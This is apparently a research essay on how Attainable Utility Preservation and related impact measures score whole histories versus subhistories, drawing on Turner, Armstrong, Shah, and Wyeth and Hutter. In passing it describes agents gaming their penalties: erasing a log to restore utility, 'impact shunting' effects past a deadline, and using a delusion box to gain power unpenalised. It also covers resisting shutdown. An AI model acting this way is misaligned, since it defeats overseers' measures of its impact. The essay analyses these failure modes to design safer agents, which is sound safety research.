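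Pitis proved that if goals can have different discount factors, no Markov reward can combine them in a way that always satisfies expected utility theory, keeps today's plans for tomorrow in line with tomorrow's preferences, and treats two options as equally good whenever they are equally good for each separate goal. A household robot that serves two people, one more patient than the other, would have the same problem.

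Pitis also questioned whether an agent should keep the old weights indefinitely, since that lets the first planner decide for all later ones. As a compromise, Pitis proposed letting the remembered weights drift back to the current ones. In one example, the agent's preference shifts over ten steps from constant play to playing every tenth step. With full memory, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 to the first planner. With no memory, it plays for five steps and then every tenth, which is worth 2.635. If it keeps 90% of the remembered weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth, which is worth 3.105. The agent can therefore eventually drop most of its past with little loss to the first planner.

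Later work has extended these results to other kinds of goals. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for each of three classes of task, which are multi-objective, risk-sensitive, and modal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that the hypothesis also excludes goals whose outcomes can't be compared with each other. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) report that Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) have studied agents that carry a running stock along with their state, which allows goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

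Abel and Ho suspect that most of the axioms have yet to be found. They also argue that the numbers in a utility function have no meaning of their own, so two functions that give the same preference ordering are equivalent. That rule works well for an agent that only has to choose. But AUP subtracts the numbers that a goal assigns after different pasts, so its designer has to check that the ordering also covers comparisons between those pasts.

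### Hammond and Machina

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether to judge only what remains of a decision. The economist Peter Hammond, recently in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), holds that a person partway through a decision tree should choose as if the remaining part were the whole tree. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, present Hammond's result that anyone who does so, and whose plans consistently follow one well-behaved preference, must maximise expected utility. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objected that the rule assumes the separability in dispute. For Machina, a risk that someone has run still matters once it is over, because they have borne it. His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children,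 who would rather toss a coin than pick a child herself. Once the coin has landed, she has no reason to toss it again, although the remaining choice looks the same as the original one. A defender of Hammond's rule can answer that the fairness of the toss is itself a consequence. According to Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Hammond argued that consequences should contain everything the decision maker might care about. This saves the rule, but only by adding a record of the toss to the description of what remains, much as the counter does for "exactly once".

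## Where a whole history begins and ends

A counter for "exactly once" has to be set to "not yet" at some point, and the obvious choice is when the agent starts. But when Filan argued that utility should depend on the whole history, Turner asked what the whole history was, since people can start the agent at any time. Filan answered that it was all the actions and observations the agent had actually experienced. Turner had already told Shah that, other things being equal, we don't usually worry about when an agent is started, even though starting it later gives it a different stretch of time.

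### Two robots started a day apart

Suppose someone starts a household robot on Monday and an identical one, in an identical house, on Tuesday. Each has the goal of doing exactly five jumping jacks in all. The first robot does its five on Monday, and throughout Tuesday the two robots do and see exactly the same things. On Wednesday, the first robot should do no more jumping jacks and the second should do five. The whole-history definition gives this result, which is reasonable because each robot's goal is about its own actions.

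In an impact measure, a whole-history penalty can depend on the day a robot was switched on. If each robot considers swapping its legs for wheels on Wednesday, both would lose the same ability, but the whole-history penalty for this goal is 0 for the first robot and 1 for the second. The subhistory penalty is 1 for both. Turner has a point here, because a measure of what the robots can do shouldn't depend on when they were switched on.

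The Go game is different because its goal is about the world. For such goals, the starting time doesn't matter as long as the new agent receives the old evidence. Suppose the first robot replaces Rohin with the program on Monday, is switched off that night, and an identical robot takes over the game on Tuesday. The second robot's attainable value stays at 0.4, as it does after any swap that an agent didn't see. If the owner gives it the first robot's log, the value falls to 0. The formula E[V(W) | gh] can account for anything that happened before the start through the agent's initial probabilities.

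Filan's answer specifies what evidence the agent has, but the designer still has to decide whose actions the goal should count. The new robot can learn from a log that its predecessor did five jumping jacks, but that doesn't determine whether the goal is five by this robot or five by whichever robot has the job.

The same question can come up within the life of one robot. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists as an unsolved problem how an agent might reason about being switched off and then reactivated. Suppose a robot's goal was never to open a letter, and it has opened one. Its whole-history value is 0. But if the utility is calculated from a log that the robot can erase, restarting with an empty log brings the value back to 1. The robot then has a reason to erase the log, so a designer who uses whole histories needs to keep it where the robot can't change it.

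### Epochs and look-ahead

AUP also limits how far ahead a history extends. The agent plans up to the end of the current *epoch*, which in *Towards a New Impact Measure* might last a hundred years. When a new epoch begins, the history that the main utility function scores is extended by a hundred years. It still starts at step 1, so it includes what the agent did in the first epoch, but the penalties from that epoch no longer count.

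An auxiliary goal scores a stretch of fixed length, and both ends of that stretch move forward with the moment of evaluation. A look-ahead that is too short distorts both definitions. Suppose it covers four actions and the goal is exactly five jumping jacks. Under the subhistory definition, the attainable value is always 0 because five jumping jacks never fit into four actions, so the penalty for this goal is 0 even if the robot loses its legs. Under the whole-history definition, the value starts at 0 but rises to 1 after the first jumping jack, because the other four now fit. Turner avoided such cases by making the look-ahead at least as long as the epoch.

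Even so, the end of the epoch matters, because the agent's plan ends there and scoring for the main penalty begins. If the epoch and the look-ahead are both a hundred years, scoring always stops at year 200. An action in year 1 whose effects take 150 years to appear can add to the penalty, but the same action in year 99 can't, because its effects appear in year 249. Turner acknowledged that the penalty covers less of the long term as the epoch runs out, and asked how much this would lead agents to wait.

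An agent might also build something that delays its impact until after the epoch or the look-ahead, a trick Turner called *impact shunting*. Turner proposed heavily penalizing any action that doesn't make the main goal more attainable than doing nothing would, since arranging a delay usually doesn't help with the goal.

Moving the end forward at every step, so that the agent always plans for the next hundred years, would remove the deadline. But Turner thought this would probably make the agent inconsistent, because it would later judge its plans over a different period from the one it made them for. If the epoch were endless instead, the effect of making one paperclip would probably fade to nothing over time. The agent measures all its penalties in units of that effect, and when the unit is 0, AUP's rules make the agent do nothing.

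### Scoring a run that stops early

So far, the designer has chosen where the history ends. But somebody may switch the agent off before then, or it may break down. Suppose a utility function scores runs of a thousand steps and returns 1 if the agent does X exactly once. The agent does X at step 40 and is switched off at step 60. The function has no score for a 60-step run, and the possible completions of that run would get different scores depending on whether the agent does X again.

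One way to score a run that is cut short is to treat it as if it had been due to end there. Another is to give it the lowest score that any continuation could have earned.

| Goal | Stopped before any X: as it stands | Stopped before any X: worst continuation | Stopped after one X: as it stands | Stopped after one X: worst continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one X | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one X | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
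| No X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-continuation rule gives full credit only for an achievement that nothing later could undo. Scoring the run as it stands seems more natural for a scrapped robot, because it will never do X again.

AUP's rule that an empty tape scores 0 differs from both. After a shutdown, even "no X from now on" scores 0, although a deactivated robot certainly won't do X. This is wrong as a score for the outcome, but AUP only needs a measure of what the agent is able to do.

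The rule also gives the agent a reason not to switch itself off. In Turner's example with three squares, an agent that switches itself off loses the 5% of cases in which the human would have left it on, so the penalty is 0.05, or 0.1 after scaling. Turner wanted the agent to respect what would have happened anyway, whether that was being switched off or staying on. The rule doesn't specify how to treat a stretch that begins before the shutdown and ends after it, so each utility function can follow its own convention.

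### Hypotheses that stop predicting

A more general treatment of histories that end early comes from research on AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI predicts by combining an enormous class of hypotheses about its surroundings, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) describes an early proposal to replace the sum of rewards with a single utility for the entire sequence of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, rigorously analyzed AIXI with a utility function of this kind.

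Each of AIXI's hypotheses corresponds to a program that outputs predictions step by step. Some of these programs stop making predictions after a while, either because they halt or because they run forever without further output. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so AIXI can't exclude them, and its probabilities may not add up to 1. After some history, a hypothesis might give a probability of 0.5 to the lamp being on next and 0.3 to its being off, with the other 0.2 missing. Researchers had a standard formula for handling this when utility was a sum of rewards, but for a general utility function they have to specify what the missing 0.2 means.

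It could be a chance of death, in which case the history really does end there. The designer then has to give a score to every finite history as well as to every endless one. Let P(x) be the probability that the history stops right after x. The value of a policy is

Σ(x) P(x) · u(x) + E

where E is the contribution of the endless histories, each weighted by its probability.

Alternatively, the missing probability could mean ignorance. The world goes on, but the hypothesis gives no information about how. The missing 0.2 could then belong to any continuation, so there is a whole set of probability distributions that the agent can't choose between. Wyeth and Hutter consider a cautious agent that evaluates each policy by the least favourable distribution in the set. The value becomes

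Σ(x) P(x) · (lowest u of any endless continuation of x) + E

The two formulas differ only in the score they give to x. The second uses the worst-continuation rule from the table, so it doesn't need separate scores for finite histories. The worst continuation may include actions the agent would never choose, such as doing X again.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the first formula with a "perilous" environment. At each step the agent chooses action 1, which is safe and gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which is risky and gives a reward of 2. Action 2 has a ½ chance of ending the history before the agent receives the reward. The reward at step t has a weight of (½)ᵗ. Under the death reading, a history that ends is worth the rewards collected before it ended.

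An agent that always plays safe receives every reward, and its policy is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. An agent that always takes the risk is still going to receive the reward at step t with probability (½)ᵗ, so its policy is worth

2 × (½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ⅛ × ⅛ + …) = 2 × ⅓ = ⅔

The safe policy is better. Under the ignorance reading, however, the worst that can follow a break is a reward of 1 at every remaining step, because the example has no lower reward. These rewards add ⅔ to the risky policy's value, raising it to 4/3, so the risky policy is now better.

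A third option is to ignore the missing probability and scale up the rest until it adds up to 1. In the lamp example, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. In the perilous environment, the agent would then be certain of receiving 2 at every step.

| What the missing probability means | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Death, keeping the rewards so far | 1 | ⅔ |
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
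| Nothing, so the rest is scaled up | 1 | 2 |

If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would give no reward, and the second row would be the same as the first. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values always agree when utility is a discounted sum of rewards, no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. The standard AIXI formula therefore fits either interpretation in that case.

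Under the death reading, which policy is better also depends on where the designer puts zero. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, the safe policy is worth −2 and the risky one −⅓, because an agent that dies early avoids the losses still to come. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found that agents with only negative rewards can become suicidal for this reason. In a run that never ends, the subtraction would not change which policy is better. The worst-continuation rule also avoids the problem, because the score for a broken-off history falls by the same amount as all the others. The policies are then worth −2 and −5/3, and their ranking is unchanged. AUP avoids the problem too, since none of its auxiliary goals can score lower than the 0 for an empty tape.

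### Death or ignorance?

Wyeth doubts that the missing probability has much to do with death. AIXI models itself as standing outside its surroundings, like someone playing a video game, so its hypotheses aren't about the machine it runs on. *I "invented" semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* explains that predictions tend to stop after histories that are simple to describe. The agent's destruction might be one such point, but nothing dangerous happens at many others. AIXI could also expect somebody to smash its hardware without expecting its history to end, because it might predict a black screen from then on.

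That favours ignorance, but Wyeth sees no obvious reason why an ignorant agent should assume the worst. A commenter suggested that an agent should because it can't steer events it can't predict, so these will probably turn out worse than the ones it can.

Scaling up the remaining probabilities has some mathematical support. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider sequences of bits in which every second bit copies the one before it and an adversary chooses the others. AIXI's kind of predictor can fail to learn this simple rule, but after scaling it always learns it eventually. But if a risky action can destroy the agent, scaling removes the information the agent needs.

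The choice is easier for the designer of a particular robot than for AIXI. The robot's model can include being switched off as an event with its own probability, separate from any gaps in its predictions. The designer can then choose a score for runs that end in shutdown and a different rule for cases where the model has nothing to predict.

### Computing the value

The choice of reading also affects what a program can work out about a policy's value. No program can compute AIXI's values exactly, but some are *lower semicomputable*, which means that a program can produce a rising series of estimates that approach the true value. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-continuation value is lower semicomputable if the hypotheses and the utility function are too, and the utility function is continuous in a sense explained below. The same holds for the value of the best policy.

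A program can never establish that a hypothesis has stopped producing predictions for good. Under the ignorance reading, the program can use the lowest score among the possible continuations for now. If the hypothesis later produces another prediction, this rules out some continuations, and the lowest score among the rest can only stay the same or rise. Under the death reading, a new prediction can lower the estimate, because a history that seemed to have ended with a score of 0 may turn out to continue with negative rewards.

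This doesn't make the best policy itself computable. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that no program can converge on AIXI's exact behaviour by revising its guesses, but a program can do so for policies arbitrarily close to the best. Those approximations don't need estimates that only rise, so the new result doesn't directly improve them.

### Goals with no best policy

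With endless histories, there may not even be a best policy to approximate. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent can take action 1 at any step t. The first time it does, it receives 1 − 1/t, and it never receives anything else. It would get 0.9 by waiting until step 10 and 0.99 by waiting until step 100. Waiting one more step is always better, but if the agent waits forever it gets nothing.

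Goals about the infinite tail of a history can have the same problem. Suppose a robot's goal is for the lamp to stay lit forever from some point on. The robot can repair the lamp once, at a step of its choice. A repair at step t lasts forever with probability 1 − 1/t and otherwise ruins the lamp. Without a repair, the lamp flickers forever. By waiting long enough, the robot can bring its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes, but no plan is best because a later repair is always more reliable. If the robot keeps postponing the repair for this reason, it never makes one, and its utility is 0.

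Cutting off the past makes no difference to this goal, but only because no finite number of steps can determine the score. If the lamp eventually stays lit, it does so whether we count from Monday or Tuesday, so the whole-history and subhistory definitions give every endless run the same score.

Wyeth and Hutter show that every *continuous* utility function has a best policy. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if the first n steps of any endless history determine its score as closely as one likes, for large enough n. The lamp goal isn't continuous, because after any number of steps the score can still turn out to be 0 or 1. A goal that depends only on the infinite tail is continuous only if it gives every history the same score. Some discontinuous tail goals still have a best policy. For example, if the goal is to do X infinitely often and the robot can always do X, it can do X at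 every step.

Under the death reading, continuity applies to finite histories too. The longer a history lasts before it ends, the closer its score must be to the score of the endless history it was following. A rule that gives 0 to every whole history ending in a shutdown violates this condition, unless all endless histories also score 0. AUP can still use its empty-tape rule because it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. That leaves finitely many possible plans, so there is always a best one.

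A deadline affects the best plan. If the lamp robot's epoch ends at step 1,000 and the goal is for the repair to last, the robot should wait until step 1,000 to make it. Discounting favors an earlier repair. If a lasting repair at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ, the robot should make it at step 4, where the expected utility is 0.75 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.49.

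## When every function of a history counts as a goal

Any rule that gives each history a number counts as a whole-history utility, so the definition covers far more than ordinary goals such as keeping a lamp lit, collecting coins or beating a friend at Go. A robot with two actions and two possible observations has 64 possible histories after three steps, so there are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, utility functions that mark each history as a success or a failure. Hardly any of them is a goal in the ordinary sense. For example, one might return 1 only if the robot turns left at step 2 and sees a red light at step 3.

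In its most general form, AUP uses every computable function of this kind as an auxiliary goal. A statement about "all goals" then covers a huge number of functions that nobody would want to maximise, and it can be true for uninteresting reasons.

### A theorem that is too easy to prove

Theorem 1 of *Towards a New Impact Measure* concerns an action a that changes the attainable utility of the agent's main goal, compared with doing nothing. According to the theorem, there is then at least one other function u for which

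Qᵤ(ga) ≠ Qᵤ(g∅)

Turner concluded that an agent can't avoid the penalty with a clever plan. Unless doing nothing already maximises the main goal, every plan that maximises it must change the attainable value of some other goal.

Turner's proof starts with an action that makes the main goal more attainable. The agent always has full control over its own actions, so the improvement must come from what it expects to observe. Some observation that the main goal scores highly must have become more likely. Any other function that scores this observation highly then becomes more attainable too, and at least one such function exists. The argument for a decrease is similar.

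A commenter under the post pointed out a gap, which is that an action can make a favourable observation more likely and still lower a function's expected score, because it may also make an unfavourable one more likely. Suppose a function gives three possible observations scores of 1, 0.8 and 0. If the agent does nothing, their probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the expected score is 0.76. If the agent acts, the probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Acting makes the best observation twice as likely but lowers the expected score to 0.4.

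The commenter also gave a shorter proof that avoids the problem. Let u return 1 for every history that begins with g followed by a, and 0 for every history that begins with g followed by ∅. The attainable value of u is then 1 after the action and 0 after doing nothing. (If this happens to be the main goal itself, we can use 0.5 in place of 1 to get a different function.)

This proves the theorem, but it also shows that the theorem is not very informative. The proof never uses the assumption that the action affects the main goal. It requires only that a isn't the null action, so it applies to waving an arm as well as to burning down a house. The theorem as stated has an even simpler proof. If we halve all the main goal's scores, we get the same goal in different units, which counts as a formally distinct function and whose attainable value changes whenever the main goal's does.

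Shah suggested to Turner that Theorem 1 shows only that the penalty biases the agent towards inaction, not that it measures impact. Turner thought the theorem showed somewhat more, since it rules out any complete plan that advances the agent's goal without changing anything else. Shah replied that for utility functions on full histories the theorem "feels decidedly trivial", but left open whether the same was true for functions on subhistories.

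Scoring only a later part of the history gives different results from scoring all of it if the later part starts late enough. In AUP's main penalty, scoring starts with the last action of the plan. When the penalty is computed for an earlier action, the agent does nothing during the scored part in either of the futures being compared. The commenter's function therefore produces no penalty for earlier actions, because the action it rewards isn't scored. It still produces one for the last action, which is scored. If a robot waves its arm early in its plan, and this makes no difference to what it can observe later, the subhistory penalty for waving is 0, even if the auxiliary goals include every computable function.

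### A charge for every action

Under the whole-history definition, waving can't have a penalty of 0 if every computable function is an auxiliary goal, because some functions depend on the wave itself. If a robot can do nothing, wave, or push past the table with the vase, there are eight ways to mark each of these three actions as a success or a failure. Four of the eight mark waving differently from doing nothing, and four mark pushing differently from doing nothing. If these eight functions were the only auxiliary goals and had equal weights, waving and pushing would both have a penalty of ½, regardless of their effects.

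Turner was aware of this and called it a "deontological penalty", after the kind of ethics that judges acts themselves rather than their results. *Towards a New Impact Measure* divides the computable functions into those that always return the same score (except for the empty tape), odd ones that switch between 0 and 1 after some particular history, and those on which an agent can score better with more effort. Turner wanted the penalty to reflect the last group, in which resources matter, and tried to achieve this by scoring only what follows the plan. Turner also divided by the penalty for the reference action to smooth out any remaining deontological penalty, which should be about the same for every action.

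But dividing doesn't remove a fixed charge, which makes large and small effects look more alike. Suppose the charge is 0.25 for every action except doing nothing, and each action's effects add the amount shown below. The robot can reach the study by pushing past the table in one action or by taking four careful steps round it. The unit is the penalty for making one paperclip.

| Action | Penalty for effects alone | In units | Penalty with the charge | In units |
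|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make one paperclip | 0.005 | 1 | 0.255 | 1 |
| Take one step round the table | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.251 | 0.98 |
| Push past the table | 0.200 | 40 | 0.450 | 1.76 |

With a limit of N = 10 and a parcel worth 1, the score is 1 minus the number of units divided by 10. Without the charge, the four steps score 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, and pushing past the table is far over the limit. With the charge, the four steps score 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 and pushing scores 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. The robot now breaks the vase because that takes fewer actions.

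The charge also depends on how the designer divides behaviour into actions. If the designer counts each of the hundred motor commands in one step as an action, the robot incurs the charge a hundred times. Turner noted that AUP's total penalty can only grow when actions are split more finely, and thought this needn't be a problem. But if most of the penalty came from the charge, splitting actions finely would leave the robot hardly able to move.

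Shah criticised Turner's list of desirable properties for an impact measure with an extreme case. A flat penalty of 1.01 for every action would satisfy nearly all of them, but the agent would never do anything, because the main goal is worth at most 1. A whole-history penalty over all computable functions behaves more like this flat penalty the more weight it gives to functions that score the action itself.

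This is the strongest argument for scoring subhistories. In the jumping jacks example, the objection to scoring whole histories was that it gives the agent credit for past achievements. Here, it also makes the penalty include many goals that have nothing to do with ability. Scoring subhistories removes most of those goals without the designer having to identify them.

The additional calculation that Turner suggested doesn't remove every charge. It starts with the action being evaluated, so it still includes the charge, and the agent uses the larger of the two results. Starting one step later would remove the charge, but it would also leave out the agent's command to replace Rohin in the Go game, which is the evidence of the swap.

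A designer who wants to keep the past in the utility functions could instead subtract the penalty for merely acting, if it is the same for every action. It probably varies slightly, because functions with shorter programs get more weight and some actions are easier to describe than others. Choosing a short list of auxiliary goals is simpler. Neither "flowers in the vase" nor "charging light on" scores a wave itself, so a whole-history penalty based on these two goals doesn't penalize merely acting. The argument for subhistories is therefore strong only if the designer won't choose such a list.

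### Armstrong's symmetry argument

Stuart Armstrong's argument is more general than the Go example Filan compared it to, because it also applies when the utility functions take the whole history as input.

Suppose a robot can start by pressing a left switch (L), pressing a right switch (R) or doing nothing. The left switch turns off the heating in a neighbour's greenhouse, and the right switch isn't connected to anything. The robot knows this, but it will never see the greenhouse or hear about it. Its model therefore predicts the same observations after all three actions, whatever the robot does next.

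For any history x, let σ(x) be the same history with L and R exchanged in the first step. A history that begins with neither stays as it is. Each utility function u then has a partner u* defined by

u*(x) = u(σ(x))

The partner treats the right switch exactly as u treats the left one, and vice versa. Write Q(u, a) for the attainable utility of u after the action a. Since the switches lead to the same observations with the same probabilities,

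Q(u*, R) = Q(u, L) and Q(u*, ∅) = Q(u, ∅)

and therefore

| Q(u*, ∅) − Q(u*, R) | = | Q(u, ∅) − Q(u, L) |

Each term in the penalty for the left switch therefore equals a term in the penalty for the right switch, except perhaps in its weight. Exchanging L and R twice restores the original function, so the exchange pairs up the functions exactly and leaves the set of all computable functions unchanged. A program for u* needs little more than a program for u and an instruction to exchange two names, so Armstrong took the two programs to be about equally long. The two switches then have about the same penalty, although one kills the neighbour's plants and the other does nothing. The penalties for the robot's later actions match in the same way.

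The whole history records which switch the robot pressed, and a suitable function can use that record. Suppose the plants survive with probability 0.9 if the heating stays on and 0.1 if it doesn't. The first goal below is the expected survival of the plants, given the robot's history, and the second is the goal paired with it.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Left switch | Right switch |
|---|---|---|---|
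| The plants survive | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The plants would survive if the switches were wired the other way round | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the designer uses only the first goal, the penalty is 0.8 for the left switch and 0 for the right one, as we want. If the designer uses both goals with equal weights, each switch has a penalty of 0.4. The full set always contains both goals, and they are equally simple as rules about sequences of actions and observations. Under the subhistory definition, with scoring that starts after the switch, both penalties are 0 because the later observations are the same.

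So including the past is necessary for telling these two switches apart, but it isn't sufficient. The auxiliary goals must also concern the real world, and they must not carry the same weight as their mirror images. Armstrong accepted that histories carry information about the world, and that one could define a goal as the agent's best guess about some real quantity. A set of such goals would solve the problem, but it would closely resemble Armstrong's own earlier proposal, which measures impact through a very large, carefully chosen collection of facts about the world. Turner had hoped that the formal properties of actions and observations would be enough.

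A set that gives more weight to simple descriptions of the *world* might also break the symmetry. "The plants survive" is shorter than its partner in a language that already has words for plants and heating. But the designer would have to supply that language, and Turner wanted a measure that didn't depend on any one way of describing the world.

Armstrong also gave an example of the opposite error. Suppose an action permanently changes which command produces which movement, according to a complicated rule that the agent knows. The agent can still do everything it could do before by choosing different commands, so the action has hardly changed the world. But its penalty can be very large, because AUP's forecasts assume that the agent keeps issuing the null command, which now produces various movements. Turner replied that the action does impair the agent's ability to follow its programmed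 plan of doing nothing. Armstrong thought this showed that AUP measures something slightly different from impact, but he didn't pursue the objection, since overestimating a harmless action's impact would rarely lead to bad behaviour.

### The appeal to intent verification

Turner's main reply to the symmetry argument was *intent verification*, the rule already proposed against impact shunting. The rule gives any action that doesn't help with the main goal a penalty of 1.01, which is enough to exclude it. Turner argued that an agent trying to get around the impact penalty would need to take many steps that don't serve its main goal, and the rule would exclude every plan containing such a step.

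This rule may prevent some bad behaviour, but it doesn't change how impact is measured. If the robot's main goal is to deliver a parcel, neither switch helps, so the rule forbids both. If its main goal is to reduce the street's electricity use, turning off the greenhouse heating helps, so the rule allows it. But the impact penalty is still about the same as for pressing a switch that isn't connected to anything.

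Armstrong doubted that the rule would work even for its intended purpose. An agent that holds back to keep its impact low isn't doing the best it can for its main goal. Armstrong argued that if we divide its behaviour finely enough, some of its individual actions must make that goal less attainable. Suppose a machine asks an agent how many paperclips it wants, the agent answers "one", and the machine asks whether it is sure it doesn't want more. Answering "yes" is a bad move for an agent that values paperclips, but it is what a low-impact agent should do. Armstrong concluded that the rule can't separate honest restraint from attempts to get around the penalty.

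Turner answered that an action, such as making a single paperclip, can be better than doing nothing without being the best one, so there should be gentle plans in which every step passes the test. Turner said that how far this holds is an open question, and asked for suggestions on relaxing the rule. Armstrong repeated the objection and offered to continue in private, leaving the public exchange unresolved.

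Another commenter pointed out that in a fully predictable world, an agent that can carry out its plan equally well later gains nothing by taking the first step now, so the rule forbids that step until the last possible moment. Turner agreed but didn't expect such situations to be common.

Turner later conceded that AUP with random auxiliary rewards has a related weakness. An agent with a delusion box could keep all the auxiliary values constant and so gain a catastrophic amount of power without a penalty.

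### Power and the choice of what to score

Turner's hopes for AUP relied on *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on or gathering resources. In the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner asks whether we can build capable agents that don't seek power on their own, even without fully solving how to align them with human interests. In related work, Turner showed that whether power is useful for "most" utility functions depends on which parts of the history they score.

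Turner's example is an agent that sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, nothing it does afterwards affects the image. Otherwise, it stays in control.

A small version has four pixels and three steps. After flipping pixel 1, the agent can see only one sequence of images. After flipping pixel 2, it has two free choices among four pixels, so it can produce 4 × 4 = 16 different sequences. If we take any utility function that scores the sequence of images and shuffle its scores among these 17 sequences in every possible way, the highest score lands on each sequence equally often. Flipping pixel 2 is therefore at least as good as flipping pixel 1 in at least 16 of every 17 shuffles. With fifty steps instead of three, flipping pixel 2 allows about 3 × 10²⁹ sequences while flipping pixel 1 still allows only one, so keeping control is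 at least as good in almost every shuffle.

This changes if the utility function also scores the agent's actions. The agent that flipped pixel 1 can still issue 16 different sequences of commands. The commands do nothing, but a function can give each sequence a different score. There are now 16 histories on each side, so exactly as many shuffles strictly favour losing control as keeping it. Turner concluded that agents with arbitrary goals of this kind would mostly seem to twitch at random. The result applies to predictable environments. Turner expected no interesting tendency towards power in unpredictable ones either, but didn't work out the details.

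Goals that depend only on the final state fall in between. The third row of the table covers the case where a light next to the image shows whether the agent is still in control. An agent that flips pixel 2 first can reach seven different final images.

| What the function scores | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Shuffles in which pixel 2 is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the images | 1 | 16 | at least 16 in 17 |
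| All the images and actions | 16 | 16 | at least half |
| Only the final image and the light | 1 | 7 | at least 7 in 8 |

Turner inferred that a randomly chosen utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous in an agent like AIXI than a randomly chosen reward function in an ordinary reinforcement learner. These results describe agents that choose optimally for their utility function. Turner later warned against assuming that a trained system's goal is its reward function, so the results don't directly predict what trained systems will do.

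AUP's auxiliary goals score both actions and observations, which is the case where Turner found no tendency towards power. Suppose we give every history a random score between 0 and 1. Flipping pixel 1 removes the agent's control, while flipping pixel 2 or 3 preserves it, so we use the attainable value after flipping pixel 3 as a baseline. If the functions score only images, the attainable value differs from this baseline by 0.45 on average after flipping pixel 1 and by only 0.06 after flipping pixel 2, so the loss of control stands out. If the functions score actions too, both average differences are 0.06. A penalty based on such functions would be no larger for complete paralysis than for choosing a different pixel.

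Starting the scoring a step later doesn't solve this, since the paralysed agent can still choose its last two commands. AUP's rule that an empty tape scores 0 covers an agent that somebody has switched off, but not one that keeps issuing useless commands. The full version of AUP may avoid this problem because it gives simple functions more weight than complicated ones. Many simple functions depend only on observations, and control matters for those. Whether the penalty tracks power, as Turner hoped, therefore depends on the weights as well as on including every function.

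A utility function that left out actions would lose evidence such as the swap command in the Go game. The utility can instead be the expected value of some fact about the world, given the whole history. Actions then still count as evidence, but a useless command adds no utility in itself.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah pointed out that another consequence of allowing every function of a history is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose a robot walks in circles all day. As in the proof of Claim 7, let U return 1 if every action in the history is the one a circling robot would have taken, and 0 otherwise. The robot always scores 1, so it maximises U. If the behaviour is partly random, a function that returns 1 for every history will do, since nothing the robot does can lower its score.

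If utility can be any function of the whole history, even the circling robot acts like a maximiser of expected utility, so acting like one doesn't imply pursuing a goal ruthlessly. Anyone who argues that a highly intelligent system will be ruthless because it must act like such a maximiser therefore needs a further assumption about what the system's goal concerns.

Restricting utility functions to subhistories makes the claim less empty, but not usefully. Suppose a robot cleans the hall on its first day, the study on its second, and so on. If the robot expects the same observations on both mornings, a subhistory function that starts afresh each morning can't strictly favour the hall on the first day and the study on the second. The restriction rules out this sensible cleaning routine but still allows walking in circles, because the goal "circle from now on" doesn't depend on the past.

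A claim about the robot's goal becomes informative when it names something in the world. For example, the claim that the robot is trying to keep as many rooms clean as possible is wrong if the robot walks in circles past a dirty study it could easily clean.

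## What later impact measures evaluate

In its general form, AUP allows any computable function of a history as an auxiliary goal. The agents that researchers built and tested had much simpler auxiliary goals, which concerned the present state of the agent's surroundings, such as whether a crate stands in a corner. These tests date from 2018 to 2022 and used small learning programs in simulated grids, whereas the language-model agents of 2026 handle email and write software. But the tests show when an impact measure can safely ignore the past and when the past still matters.

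### Board states

For *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner tested AUP in seven small worlds, with auxiliary goals that depended only on the present board. In nearly all these worlds, the board also determined what could happen next, so two histories that ended with the same board had the same attainable values. Filan's swap can't go unnoticed in such a world, because the board would have to include who chooses the opponent's moves.

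Someone objected that passing the tests in the seven worlds was like showing AIXI's intelligence by having it play tic-tac-toe. Turner acknowledged that none of the worlds required complicated utility functions.

### Random rewards over states

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the history with the state in the formula itself. Their auxiliary goals are reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted sum of Rᵢ that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does its best for Rᵢ. The penalty is

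Penalty(s, a) = Σ(i) | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

and the agent learns to maximise

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σ(i) Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the main reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The definition lets an auxiliary reward depend on the action too, but in the experiments each one was just a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each state.

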